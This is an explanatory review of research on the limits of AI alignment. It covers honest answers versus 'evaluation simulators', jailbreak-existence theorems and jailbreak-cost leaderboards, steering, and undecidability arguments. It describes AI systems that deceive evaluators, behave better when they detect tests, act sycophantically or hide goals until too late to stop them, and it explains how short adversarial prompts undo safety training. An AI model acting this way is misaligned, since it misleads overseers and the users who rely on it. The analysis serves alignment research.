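In this framework, an agent is a full description of how a system would respond to such changes, with a policy for each one. The agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every change. Suppose the anemometer jams at "no wind", the agent learns of this, and the developers check its answers against a second station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

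### Honest, true and rewarded answers

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. That model can be wrong. A football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and call a player offside on one of the occasions when they are mistaken. The call is honest but not true.

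The definition doesn't require an agent to disclose its uncertainty. An agent that thinks there is a 51% chance that it's sunny can say "It's sunny" and count as perfectly honest, without mentioning the 49% chance that it isn't.

Under certain conditions, if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer to a question, it is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty on questions whose answers developers can check. It remains unclear how the agent will answer questions they can't check.

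Economists have designed rules that reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works only if the auctioneer hands over the object. A deployed model usually gets no reward for a particular answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting examples from the situations available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and those examples into a trained agent.

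### When the anemometer jams

Suppose the developers only ask whether it is windy, and they grade the answers against the station's anemometer, which works perfectly throughout training. One agent gives its best guess about the wind, while the other gives whatever answer it expects the graders to believe. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator, a broader term than human simulator because the grader need not be a person. After training, the anemometer jams at "no wind". Both agents learn about the jam, but the graders don't.

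| Situation | Anemometer reading | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, calm day | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| Training, windy day | Windy | Windy | Windy |
| Jammed, calm day | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| Jammed, windy day | Calm | Windy | Calm |

The two agents earn the same reward on every training case and differ only in the last row, assuming the other measurements point to wind. There, the evaluation simulator outputs "calm" although its own best estimate is that the wind is blowing. An agent that hadn't learned about the jam might also output "calm", but that would be an honest mistake.

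This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent achieves the intended goal as well as possible in training, then competently pursues a different goal in new situations and does very poorly on the intended one. The agent's competence distinguishes this from ordinary failure, in which a model can't cope with something new.

The theorem applies to any training strategy that rewards agreement with an evaluator's best guess. Suppose the evaluator is always right in the training situations but makes mistakes in at least one other situation. Suppose also that the strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. Then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

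The proof compares two goals.

1. The first goal, U, gives 1 for a true answer. The second, Ũ, gives 1 for the answer the evaluator believes.
2. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are optimal for both goals there.
3. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong about something. The answer that scores 1 on Ũ then scores 0 on U.
4. Some agent is optimal for Ũ in every situation. By step 2 it is also optimal for U throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. In the situation from step 3, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer instead of its own best guess.

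### How much the theorem rules out

Without the assumption of indifference, the proof shows only that a capable evaluation simulator could exist, not whether training would find it. Friedl and colleagues say their result covers every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. But two strategies could give identical feedback on identical behaviour and still tend to produce different agents, because the network's design and the training algorithm favour some solutions over others. Developers have no proof that these tendencies exclude evaluation simulators, so they can't be certain of getting an honest agent, even if training usually produces one.

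According to a companion theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Suppose the anemometer stands behind a wall and reads "calm" whenever the wind blows from the north. An agent that can infer the wind's direction gets the most reward by saying "calm" on those days, and a robustly capable agent always does what gets the most reward. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because an agent that can't predict them may get the most reward by giving its own best guess.

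Human evaluators make predictable mistakes, so this second theorem's assumption about feedback is realistic. Its assumption that agents exploit every predictable mistake is much less realistic. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes and copied others. This result is better than the theorem predicts for an ideal agent, but much worse than a developer would want.

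Both theorems also assume that developers can't observe what the agent believes, and so can't reward honest answers directly. Harris and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers used activity inside a network to predict whether statements were true, in one case even when the model's own text was misleading. The theorems don't cover such methods, but *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Neel Nanda, argues that neither inspecting a network nor testing it from outside is highly reliable, and recommends using both.

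Reading beliefs also requires matching the model's concepts to human ones. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents and developers share the same variables. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the matching is easy. A predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack", and a short calculation converts one description into the other. If an advanced model had nothing that corresponded to a person's question, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

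### Infinitely many ways to pass a test

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) makes a much broader argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for *Scientific American*. He argues that no evidence gathered before a model misbehaves can reliably show that it is aligned. A language model can face practically unlimited prompts and situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is effectively infinite. Researchers can test only a tiny share of those situations. No safety test, for instance, has given a model real power over humanity.

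Arvan's example compares a rule to tell humans the truth with a rule to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything observed before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has now passed, but anyone can write the same rule with a later one. Arvan also applies the argument to research on the insides of networks, because that research too examines a model in a limited number of situations. Here he claims more than Friedl and colleagues prove.

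Arvan's argument applies equally to everything else that people learn from experience. All the evidence that gravity will work next year also fits the theory that it will stop on New Year's Day. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every green emerald anyone has examined so far is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Most people conclude from such puzzles that evidence can't give certainty, but they still rely on it when they cross a bridge. Arvan needs to explain why evidence about language models is worse than evidence about bridges.

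Arvan argues that a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide them until it was too late to stop it, a problem that doesn't arise when we test theories of gravity. This is a good reason to distrust the test results of a model that has hidden goals and can plan around the tests, but it doesn't show that training produces such a model. Arvan also recommends aligning AI the way societies align people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The evidence that these practices work on people is just as finite. If it is good enough to act on, then evidence about models can't all be worthless just because infinitely many other hypotheses fit it.

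Misaligned functions outnumber aligned ones, but this would show that a model is probably misaligned only if training picked among them at random. For example, a function that turns seven yes-or-no values into a single yes or no has 128 possible inputs. If a network has learned the right output for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 quintillion) still fit its training data. Only one of these is right about all the remaining inputs, and a typical one is wrong about half, so a network that picked at random would do no better on new inputs than guessing.

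Real networks often do much better, seemingly in part because they tend towards simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes experiments by Valle-Pérez and colleagues in which untrained networks with random parameters were biased towards simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Harris and colleagues cite further evidence that networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. This tendency counts against Arvan's example, because "tell the truth" is simpler than "tell the truth until midnight on a certain date, then lie".

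A preference for simplicity is much less reassuring about the evaluation simulator, which doesn't need an arbitrary date. An evaluation simulator needs a model of how people judge evidence, while a direct translator needs a way to turn the network's own representations into human terms, and either could be simpler. The Alignment Research Center explicitly considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster. Harris and colleagues also note that some bad rules, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), are simple and fit flawed feedback well. Because a preference for simplicity may not remove them, a handful of simple rivals to honesty is a more serious problem than Arvan's infinite list.

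*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) proves a more limited result, that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a general one covers every possible input, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Any two of these properties are achievable together. For the weather model, a developer might check a restricted set of reports thoroughly, check every possible report and wait an impractically long time, or check a sample of all reports and accept that some bad models will pass. The first option could be adequate for a model that will only ever see that kind of report.

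### Telling a test from real use

A model whose parameters stay fixed after training gives the same input the same probabilities on any day, so it can change its behaviour at a set time only if the input contains the date or some sign of it. Testers can write a false date into a prompt, but they can't as easily fake everything else about real use, such as months of untidy email or a payment that goes through.

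A model that could tell tests from real use could follow the simple rule "be honest in tests". It would pass any number of tests that it recognised, and could start lying as soon as they ended. The evaluation simulator, by contrast, disagrees with the honest agent only when the evaluator is wrong.

Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though not reliably. Some models have written in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test, and in some experiments models misbehaved less when they treated the situation as a test. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Arvan's assertion that models know when someone is testing them.

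A model can recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else, so recognition alone isn't a sign of dishonesty. But if the model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks. They can also monitor the model in use, although they may then discover a problem only after it has affected somebody.

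### Training a model to imagine a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, which uses a model's ability to predict what a judge will approve. Each training example comes with a description of the judge, including the judge's faults, so the model can learn how good answers differ from one judge to another. Developers then give the trained model a description of an ideal judge, which it never saw during training.

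In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political answers written from four slants, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Some copies were trained with a correct label for the slant of each answer, some with no labels, and some with shuffled labels. The researchers then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, asking for unbiased answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 64.8% of the results as even-handed for models trained with correct labels, compared with 49.8% for those trained without labels and 49.4% for those trained with shuffled ones.

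The original model, without this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the damage from the slanted data. The grader was also closely related to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had produced the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as indicating only the direction of the effect.

The second experiment concerned sycophancy. It gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. A label showed how suggestible the judge was, and more suggestible judges gave a higher reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. At the end, a new label described a judge who gave no reward for doing so.

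| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs for each kind of training. With correct labels, six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three stayed sycophantic. The nine runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer using the method could get either kind of model.

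The task was also easier than eliciting latent knowledge. The less suggestible judges in training rewarded correcting a wrong answer more than accepting it, so training included cases where honesty earned the most reward, and the model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter judge. In the SmartVault, no judge can detect the best fakes, and a reporter could treat "ideal judge" as meaning a very careful person watching the same video. Harris and colleagues designed the method for flawed feedback and didn't test it on models that can detect when nobody is checking.

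## Can a prompt always bring back behaviour that training suppressed?

Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) always exists, and they calculated how long the prompt has to be. Suppose an airline trains its booking assistant to be polite, and the assistant almost never insults anyone in ordinary use. Its pretraining text contained plenty of insults, and post-training may only have made them very unlikely.

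### A polite author and a rude one

The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour at a time. For politeness, "I'd be glad to help" might score +1, "The flight leaves at noon" 0 and an insult −1. A model's alignment on that behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces, which depends on the prompt.

Wolf and colleagues then write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

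P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. This is like a heavily biased coin picking either a rude author or a polite one, who then writes the whole text. Someone who reads the opening can't see the coin, but can infer from the writing which author is more likely, and so what will probably come next. The model predicts text as that reader would.

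The theorem needs two more numbers. The distinguishability, β, measures how different the authors are. Each sentence by the rude author has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the rude author is to write it than the polite author is. The natural logarithm of this ratio must average more than β, however much rude text has come before. The second number, γ, is negative, and the rude author's average score must be no higher than γ after every prompt.

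If a model can be split in this way with α above zero, then for any margin ε there exists a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

### Why a few sentences can be enough

The theorem relies on Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The reader starts with odds of α to 1 − α that the rude author is writing. Each sentence multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability under the rude author to its probability under the polite one. For suitable text, this ratio is e^β.

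Wolf and colleagues suggest, based on their experiments, that log 1/α could be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. The table uses α = e^−20 and β = 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. It also assumes that the rude author always scores −1 and the polite author always scores +1.

| Adversarial sentences so far | Chance that the rude author is writing | Average score of the next sentence |
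|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 485 million | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 in 149 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 148 in 149 | −0.99 |

The model's behaviour seems to change very little for three sentences, then collapses over the next two. Someone who tested this model only with short prompts would see no warning of the collapse.

Making the bad behaviour rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt guaranteed to bring it back. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so if further training made α a million times smaller, the prompt would grow by fewer than three sentences. The formula gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt that works, so a developer can't use it to show that prompts below some length are safe.

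Further theorems, some with extra assumptions, cover three common defences. If a developer puts a system prompt (standing instructions) before every conversation, the adversarial prompt that the theorem guarantees gets longer in proportion to those instructions. In a conversation, the user needs more text than in a single prompt, because each polite reply from the model is evidence that the polite author is writing. If the developer generates n responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt grows by (log n)/β sentences, or less than one sentence for 100 responses and a β of 5.

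### What happened to Llama 2

In 2023, Wolf and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta trained with RLHF. Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so they approximated the badly behaved component with a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly, and the well-behaved one with the original model. They estimated a β of about 20 for agreeableness and roughly half that for hostility to immigration.

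In a second experiment, they gave the chat model increasing amounts of adversarial text, sampled its responses, and classified each one by hand from its first sentence. The model lost its alignment after about three sentences of adversarial text. They had expected a similar length after separately measuring how quickly the model's predictions approached those of the badly behaved stand-in. Adding the model's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

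Wolf and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B before RLHF. After a single sentence, the pretrained model started to give bad responses, while the chat model still gave only good ones. But the pretrained model's estimated β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's on the same kind of measurement. They conjecture that RLHF may lower α and raise β at the same time, which would make bad behaviour rarer but increase how much each sentence of adversarial text does to bring it back.

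The agreement with theory is encouraging, but the stand-ins limit what it can show. A model fine-tuned to be disagreeable isn't a component that was already inside the original. The β of 20 also can't be combined with the three sentences, because the two experiments used text in different formats. Llama 2 13B chat kept behaving well with the format used to estimate the 20, so it could serve as the well-behaved component there. The experiments do establish that a short prompt could undo the safety training of one widely used model in 2023.

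### Is a real model a mixture like this?

The theorem needs a way to split a language model into components so that the same α holds for texts of every length. This is a much stronger condition than being able to split the model in theory, which anyone can do, for instance by sorting its training text by source.

Since α P₋ is part of P, the model must give every text at least α times the probability that the rude author gives it. If α is e^−20, a thousand pages of insults can be at most 485 million times less likely under the model than under the rude author. The model could reach that limit within the first few insults, but it would then have to predict further insults nearly as well as the rude author does. So the assumption already contains much of the conclusion that enough rude text will make the model predict more of it.

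Imagine an assistant that has a one in a thousand chance of producing an insult at every sentence, whatever came before. Insults are always possible, yet no prompt can make them likelier. If its other sentences score +1, its average score stays at 0.998 forever. The theorem doesn't apply, because two insults in a row are a million times less likely from this assistant than from an author who does nothing but insult people, and ten in a row are 10³⁰ times less likely. No fixed α covers every length. (A real model has a limit on how much text it can take in, so some minuscule α would work up to that limit, but the prompt that the theorem then guarantees is too long to fit.)

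A non-zero chance of bad behaviour isn't enough for the theorem to apply. A language model gives every string of text some probability, but this doesn't guarantee that α is above zero, so it doesn't follow that every model can be jailbroken. The imaginary assistant, for example, gives every insult some probability, but the α that the theorem requires is zero.

Unlike that assistant, real language models adapt to their context all the time, which is why they are useful. We don't yet know whether they adapt as completely as a mixture would. As evidence that they resemble mixtures, Wolf and colleagues show that a simple classifier can separate good statements from bad ones using the internal activity of two Llama models, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. This is weak evidence, because a model must be able to tell insults from compliments to avoid insults, so even a perfectly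 polite model would probably give similar results.

The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every prompt is also unrealistic if the components are sources of training text. Even a rude internet forum contains some recipes and condolences. This problem seems less serious, because the argument depends only on how the bad component behaves after the particular prompt that brings it out.

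The two authors must also remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that the difference between them can shrink, as long as it does so slowly enough that the total evidence still grows without limit. If it shrinks faster because the polite author has started to copy the rude one, the prompt has still brought back the rude behaviour, but if it does so because the rude author has become less rude, the guarantee fails.

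Finally, the theorem is about the model's next sentence, which could contain an insult but not a working piece of malicious software. Wolf and colleagues note that the same argument could apply to paragraphs, with different values of α and β. Even then, it wouldn't show whether the model can do the harmful task well.

### Suppressed or removed?

Post-training could change such a mixture in two ways. It could suppress the rude behaviour by reducing α while leaving the rude component intact, or remove the behaviour by damaging that component so that the model can no longer produce it. The theorem still applies after suppression, but not after complete removal.

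Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to find out which of these happens. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it, without any change to its parameters. They derived a formula for how fast this should happen if a model were a Bayesian reader. With two candidate tasks, it amounts to

odds after n examples = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)^(K × n),

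where K is how much the model learns from each example. This is the same kind of updating as in the table above. By fitting the formula to a model's predictions, Arora and colleagues could estimate the starting odds, which suppression would lower, separately from the model's knowledge of each task, which removal would damage.

In one experiment, researchers first trained small models on artificial text from five known random processes, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. Small amounts of fine-tuning sharply changed the odds the models initially gave each process, but not their knowledge of the other four. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the odds changed. A second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. DPO affected the models' knowledge more, including their knowledge of the process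 it was supposed to favour.

Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The tuned model had lower starting odds of unsafe behaviour, but with enough context the fitted probability of that behaviour still rose to its maximum. This suggests the tuning suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

The evidence depends on how well the Bayesian formula fits, and other formulas fit just as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no starting odds. On the artificial data, the Bayesian curve was better at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave, but don't claim to have proved it. The "starting odds" and "knowledge"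 are numbers in a fitted equation, and nobody has located either inside the network.

They also suggest that the result occurs because developers spend far less computing power on instruction tuning than on pretraining. If that is right, the much heavier post-training of 2026 might remove more of the behaviour than post-training did in an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. It might also just suppress the behaviour more strongly, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

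Removing a model's knowledge of an unwanted behaviour would also remove useful abilities. An assistant that knew nothing about insults couldn't screen abusive customer reviews or notice that a passenger was being harassed. It might also relearn insults from a conversation, since in-context learning can teach a model new things as well as draw on what it already knows.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

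All the theorems in Behavior Expectation Bounds concern a frozen model, whose parameters and internal workings are the same for every prompt. A developer who finds a jailbreak can retrain the model so that the jailbreak no longer works. If the retrained model is still a mixture of the right kind, the theorem guarantees that some prompt will break it too, though it may be a different one. Someone with a copy of the parameters can also retrain the model, and may not need a prompt to bring the behaviour back.

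A developer can also alter the model's internal states while it is running. Steering does this by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the activity in the network's hidden layers. Researchers find the vector's direction by comparing the activity for good and bad examples. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves that steering can guarantee good behaviour, but that it makes the model less helpful.

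Their first theorem uses scores from −1 to +1 again. If B₀ is the model's average score without steering and r is the strength of the steering, the average score with steering is at least

tanh(k × r + arctanh B₀),

where k reflects how well the steering separates good answers from bad ones. The function tanh rises steadily in the middle and flattens out as it approaches 1. For a model that starts at −0.5, with k equal to 1, a strength of 1 guarantees a score of at least 0.42, and a strength of 2 guarantees 0.90.

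The second theorem sets an upper bound on helpfulness, measured as the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. When steering is weak, this bound falls by an amount proportional to the square of the steering strength. Suppose steering at some strength lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Doubling the strength would lower it by about four points but only double the gain in alignment. Weak steering therefore gains more alignment per point of accuracy lost than strong steering does.

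Both results depend on strong assumptions. The first requires that a flat boundary separates the model's internal representations of good and bad answers, and that steering pushes across it. This has to hold for the attacker's prompt too, and an attacker would look for prompts where it doesn't. The second assumes that steering adds random noise to the model's answers on unrelated questions. Its ceiling on accuracy can also be loose. If the model gets a question right half the time, the ceiling might start at 80%, in which case the theorem doesn't show that light steering does any harm. The ceiling is more informative for questions that the model nearly always gets right.

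Wolf and colleagues tested steering on Llama 2 13B, both with and without RLHF. A strength of 2.5 was enough to raise the pretrained model's average scores from negative to positive, both for refusing harmful requests and for disagreeing with racist statements. The probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as international law and medical genetics fell roughly along the predicted curve, and they judged the loss at 2.5 acceptable. Performance on coding problems also peaked near zero steering and fell in both directions. The theory matched the shape of the curves better than their size, since the values of k that fitted the behaviour scores were mostly several times larger than those estimated from the model's internal activity.

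In the table above, each adversarial sentence lowers arctanh B₀ by β/2, or 2.5. If both frameworks hold for the same model and k is 1, the developer has to add 2.5 to the steering strength for every extra sentence, which is as much as the full strength used in the Llama 2 tests. The attacker's effort grows steadily, while the loss of helpfulness grows, at first, with the square of the steering strength. Steering could therefore defeat any particular prompt and still be a poor defence against attackers who can write prompts of any length.

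Fine-tuning may have less harmful side effects than steering. Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering. But training takes many small steps and can correct several behaviours at once, so its side effects needn't be random noise. Wolf and colleagues leave the theory of multi-step training to future work.

### How robust are the models of 2026?

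Even if a short jailbreak exists for every model, it may be very hard to find. Similarly, a 12-digit code is quick to type but hard to guess, because there are a trillion possibilities. Behavior Expectation Bounds limits how long the prompt needs to be, but not how hard it is to find. The search was easy for Llama 2 13B chat, and the question since then has been how much harder developers have made it.

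The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which get past a system's safeguards on a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its team had found one in every system it had tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, although protection still varied widely between systems.

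In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the robustness of four leading models: Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. It measured robustness by what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers ran 1,500 attacks on each model. They found universal jailbreaks for two of the models for less than $300 each, one of them for about $58. They found none for the other two, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

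Neither result refutes the theorem, since a prompt that works could still exist after 1,500 failed attacks. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. But the theorem applies equally to all four models, so it can't explain the large gap between $58 and more than $14,000. FAR.AI attributes the gap to defences that some developers already use and others could copy.

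These prices apply to complete products, in which filters check inputs and outputs and monitors may read the model's reasoning. We can't tell from them whether the strongest models can no longer produce dangerous text or whether something else now catches it. If the filters are mostly responsible, the underlying model could still be as easy to misalign as Wolf and colleagues feared, and the protection would depend on how much a filter can detect, which also has theoretical limits.

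## Do undecidability and incompleteness rule out alignment?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can catch every harmful request for some language models. Several other papers make the stronger claim that no amount of computing time would be enough to guarantee alignment, relying on theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s.

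### An assistant that waits for a counterexample

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out which any given program will do on a given input. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow or never. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). A short program could go through these even numbers in order and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

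Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program H did. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H's answer is "halts", and halts if H's answer is "runs forever". When D gets its own code as input, H's answer about D is wrong either way.

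The same limit applies to checking programs against an intention, even if somebody has written down exactly what the intention is. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it ever acts against what its user wants. Take any program P, and write a booking assistant that does three things:

1. It books the flight to Lisbon that the woman asked for.
2. It runs P in the background.
3. If P stops, it buys her a ticket to Sydney as well.

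Assuming she doesn't mind the electricity used to run P, the assistant acts against her intention if and only if P halts. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. If P is the Goldbach program, determining for certain whether this assistant is safe requires settling the conjecture.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to alignment by defining an alignment property as a set of acceptable behaviours. A behaviour covers a program's response to every input, so a violation on one input is enough to fail. Rice's theorem rules out a "universal alignment verifier" that decides for any program whether its behaviour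 is in the set.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from noticing bad behaviour. If the assistant ever buys the ticket to Sydney, somebody who keeps watching will see it. But no general procedure can approve every program that will never misbehave without also approving some that will. The theorem also applies only to what programs compute, not to the text of their code. A checker can easily decide whether code contains an instruction to charge a card, and a program without one will never buy anything.

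### From "no general test" to "no alignment"

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can decide in every case whether an AI system would harm people, or whether people could contain it. As claims about a general test, these follow from the same kind of reduction used for the booking assistant. They don't show that any particular system is harmful or impossible to contain.

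In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go much further, claiming to prove that misalignment is inevitable and that nobody can fully control AI agents. A King's College London press release, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, describes this as a demonstration that a sufficiently powerful AI system "will inevitably explore behaviours we didn't predict or plan for".

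The proof is in a separate document, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. It describes an agent that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. The agent's outputs settle on a constant value if the machine halts, and otherwise never settle. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent's outputs settle could therefore solve the halting problem. This part is sound. The supplement then extends the conclusion to "any LLM AI agent", and adds that the same proof shows that steering an AI system's behaviour is impossible.

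Neither of these further claims follows. Although no procedure works for every agent, people can still answer the question for some agents. For example, if an agent replies "OK" to every message, its outputs have settled. Settling is also different from alignment, since an agent could settle permanently on booking the wrong flight. Undecidability limits how well anyone can predict an arbitrary program, but a developer who wants a certain behaviour can choose the program. To stop the booking assistant from buying a ticket to Sydney, a developer can delete step 3 without learning whether P halts.

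Undecidability doesn't make misalignment inevitable either. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the assistant with the Goldbach program will never buy the extra ticket, even if nobody can prove the conjecture.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as inevitable, so they propose relying on many agents with different aims, which could keep one another in check. They call this "agentic neurodivergence". According to the supplement, if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the chance that all of them behave harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows. If five agents each have an independent 10% chance of behaving harmfully, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, and for some kinds of harm one is enough. Models trained on much the same web text are also unlikely to fail independently, even if their instructions differ.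 Finally, a group of agents is also a computation, so if the impossibility argument worked against one agent, it would work against the group too.

They tested the idea by having language models debate ten ethical topics. A human expert made provocative arguments to a group of proprietary models, while two small open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, did the same in a group of open models. Across 1,029 comments, the open models changed their opinions more often and expressed a wider range of ideas. This difference may not come from the models, since the two groups faced different provocateurs. The measures also track opinion and sentiment in a debate, so they can't show whether a diverse group of agents would stop one of its members from doing harm. Diversity might still be useful, but neither the theorem nor the experiment provides much evidence that it is.

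### Writing a program that is easy to check

Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must handle every possible program. Developers only have to check the program they plan to release, and they can write it so that checking is easy. Many programming languages already require this, using type checkers that reject any code they can't verify, including some that would have run correctly.

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and sketch their own proof of it, in which a model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. A developer would start with a few components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

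Melo and colleagues use halting as their main example. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. Its output may not be acceptable, but there will be an output to check. The researchers propose attaching a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system gives a default answer that the judge accepts, such as "I can't help with that". The whole system therefore never gives an answer that the judge would reject, whatever the network does.

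This proves alignment with the judge for any model that always halts. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. A judge can leave things out, just as a proxy reward can. Judges can also be easy to fool. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on classifiers for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. The classifiers performed near chance on attacks that manipulate context.

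The halting problem arises again for agents because they run a model in a loop. A language model takes a fixed number of steps to choose each token, but it might never choose the token that ends its answer, so developers impose a maximum length. Even with that limit, an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never reach a final result for a judge to examine. A judge that checks each output separately could also miss harm that results from many steps together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps. If the booking assistant gave up on P after an hour, anyone could run it in a simulation for an hour to find out whether it would buy the extra ticket. However, an agent with such a limit can't complete tasks that take longer.

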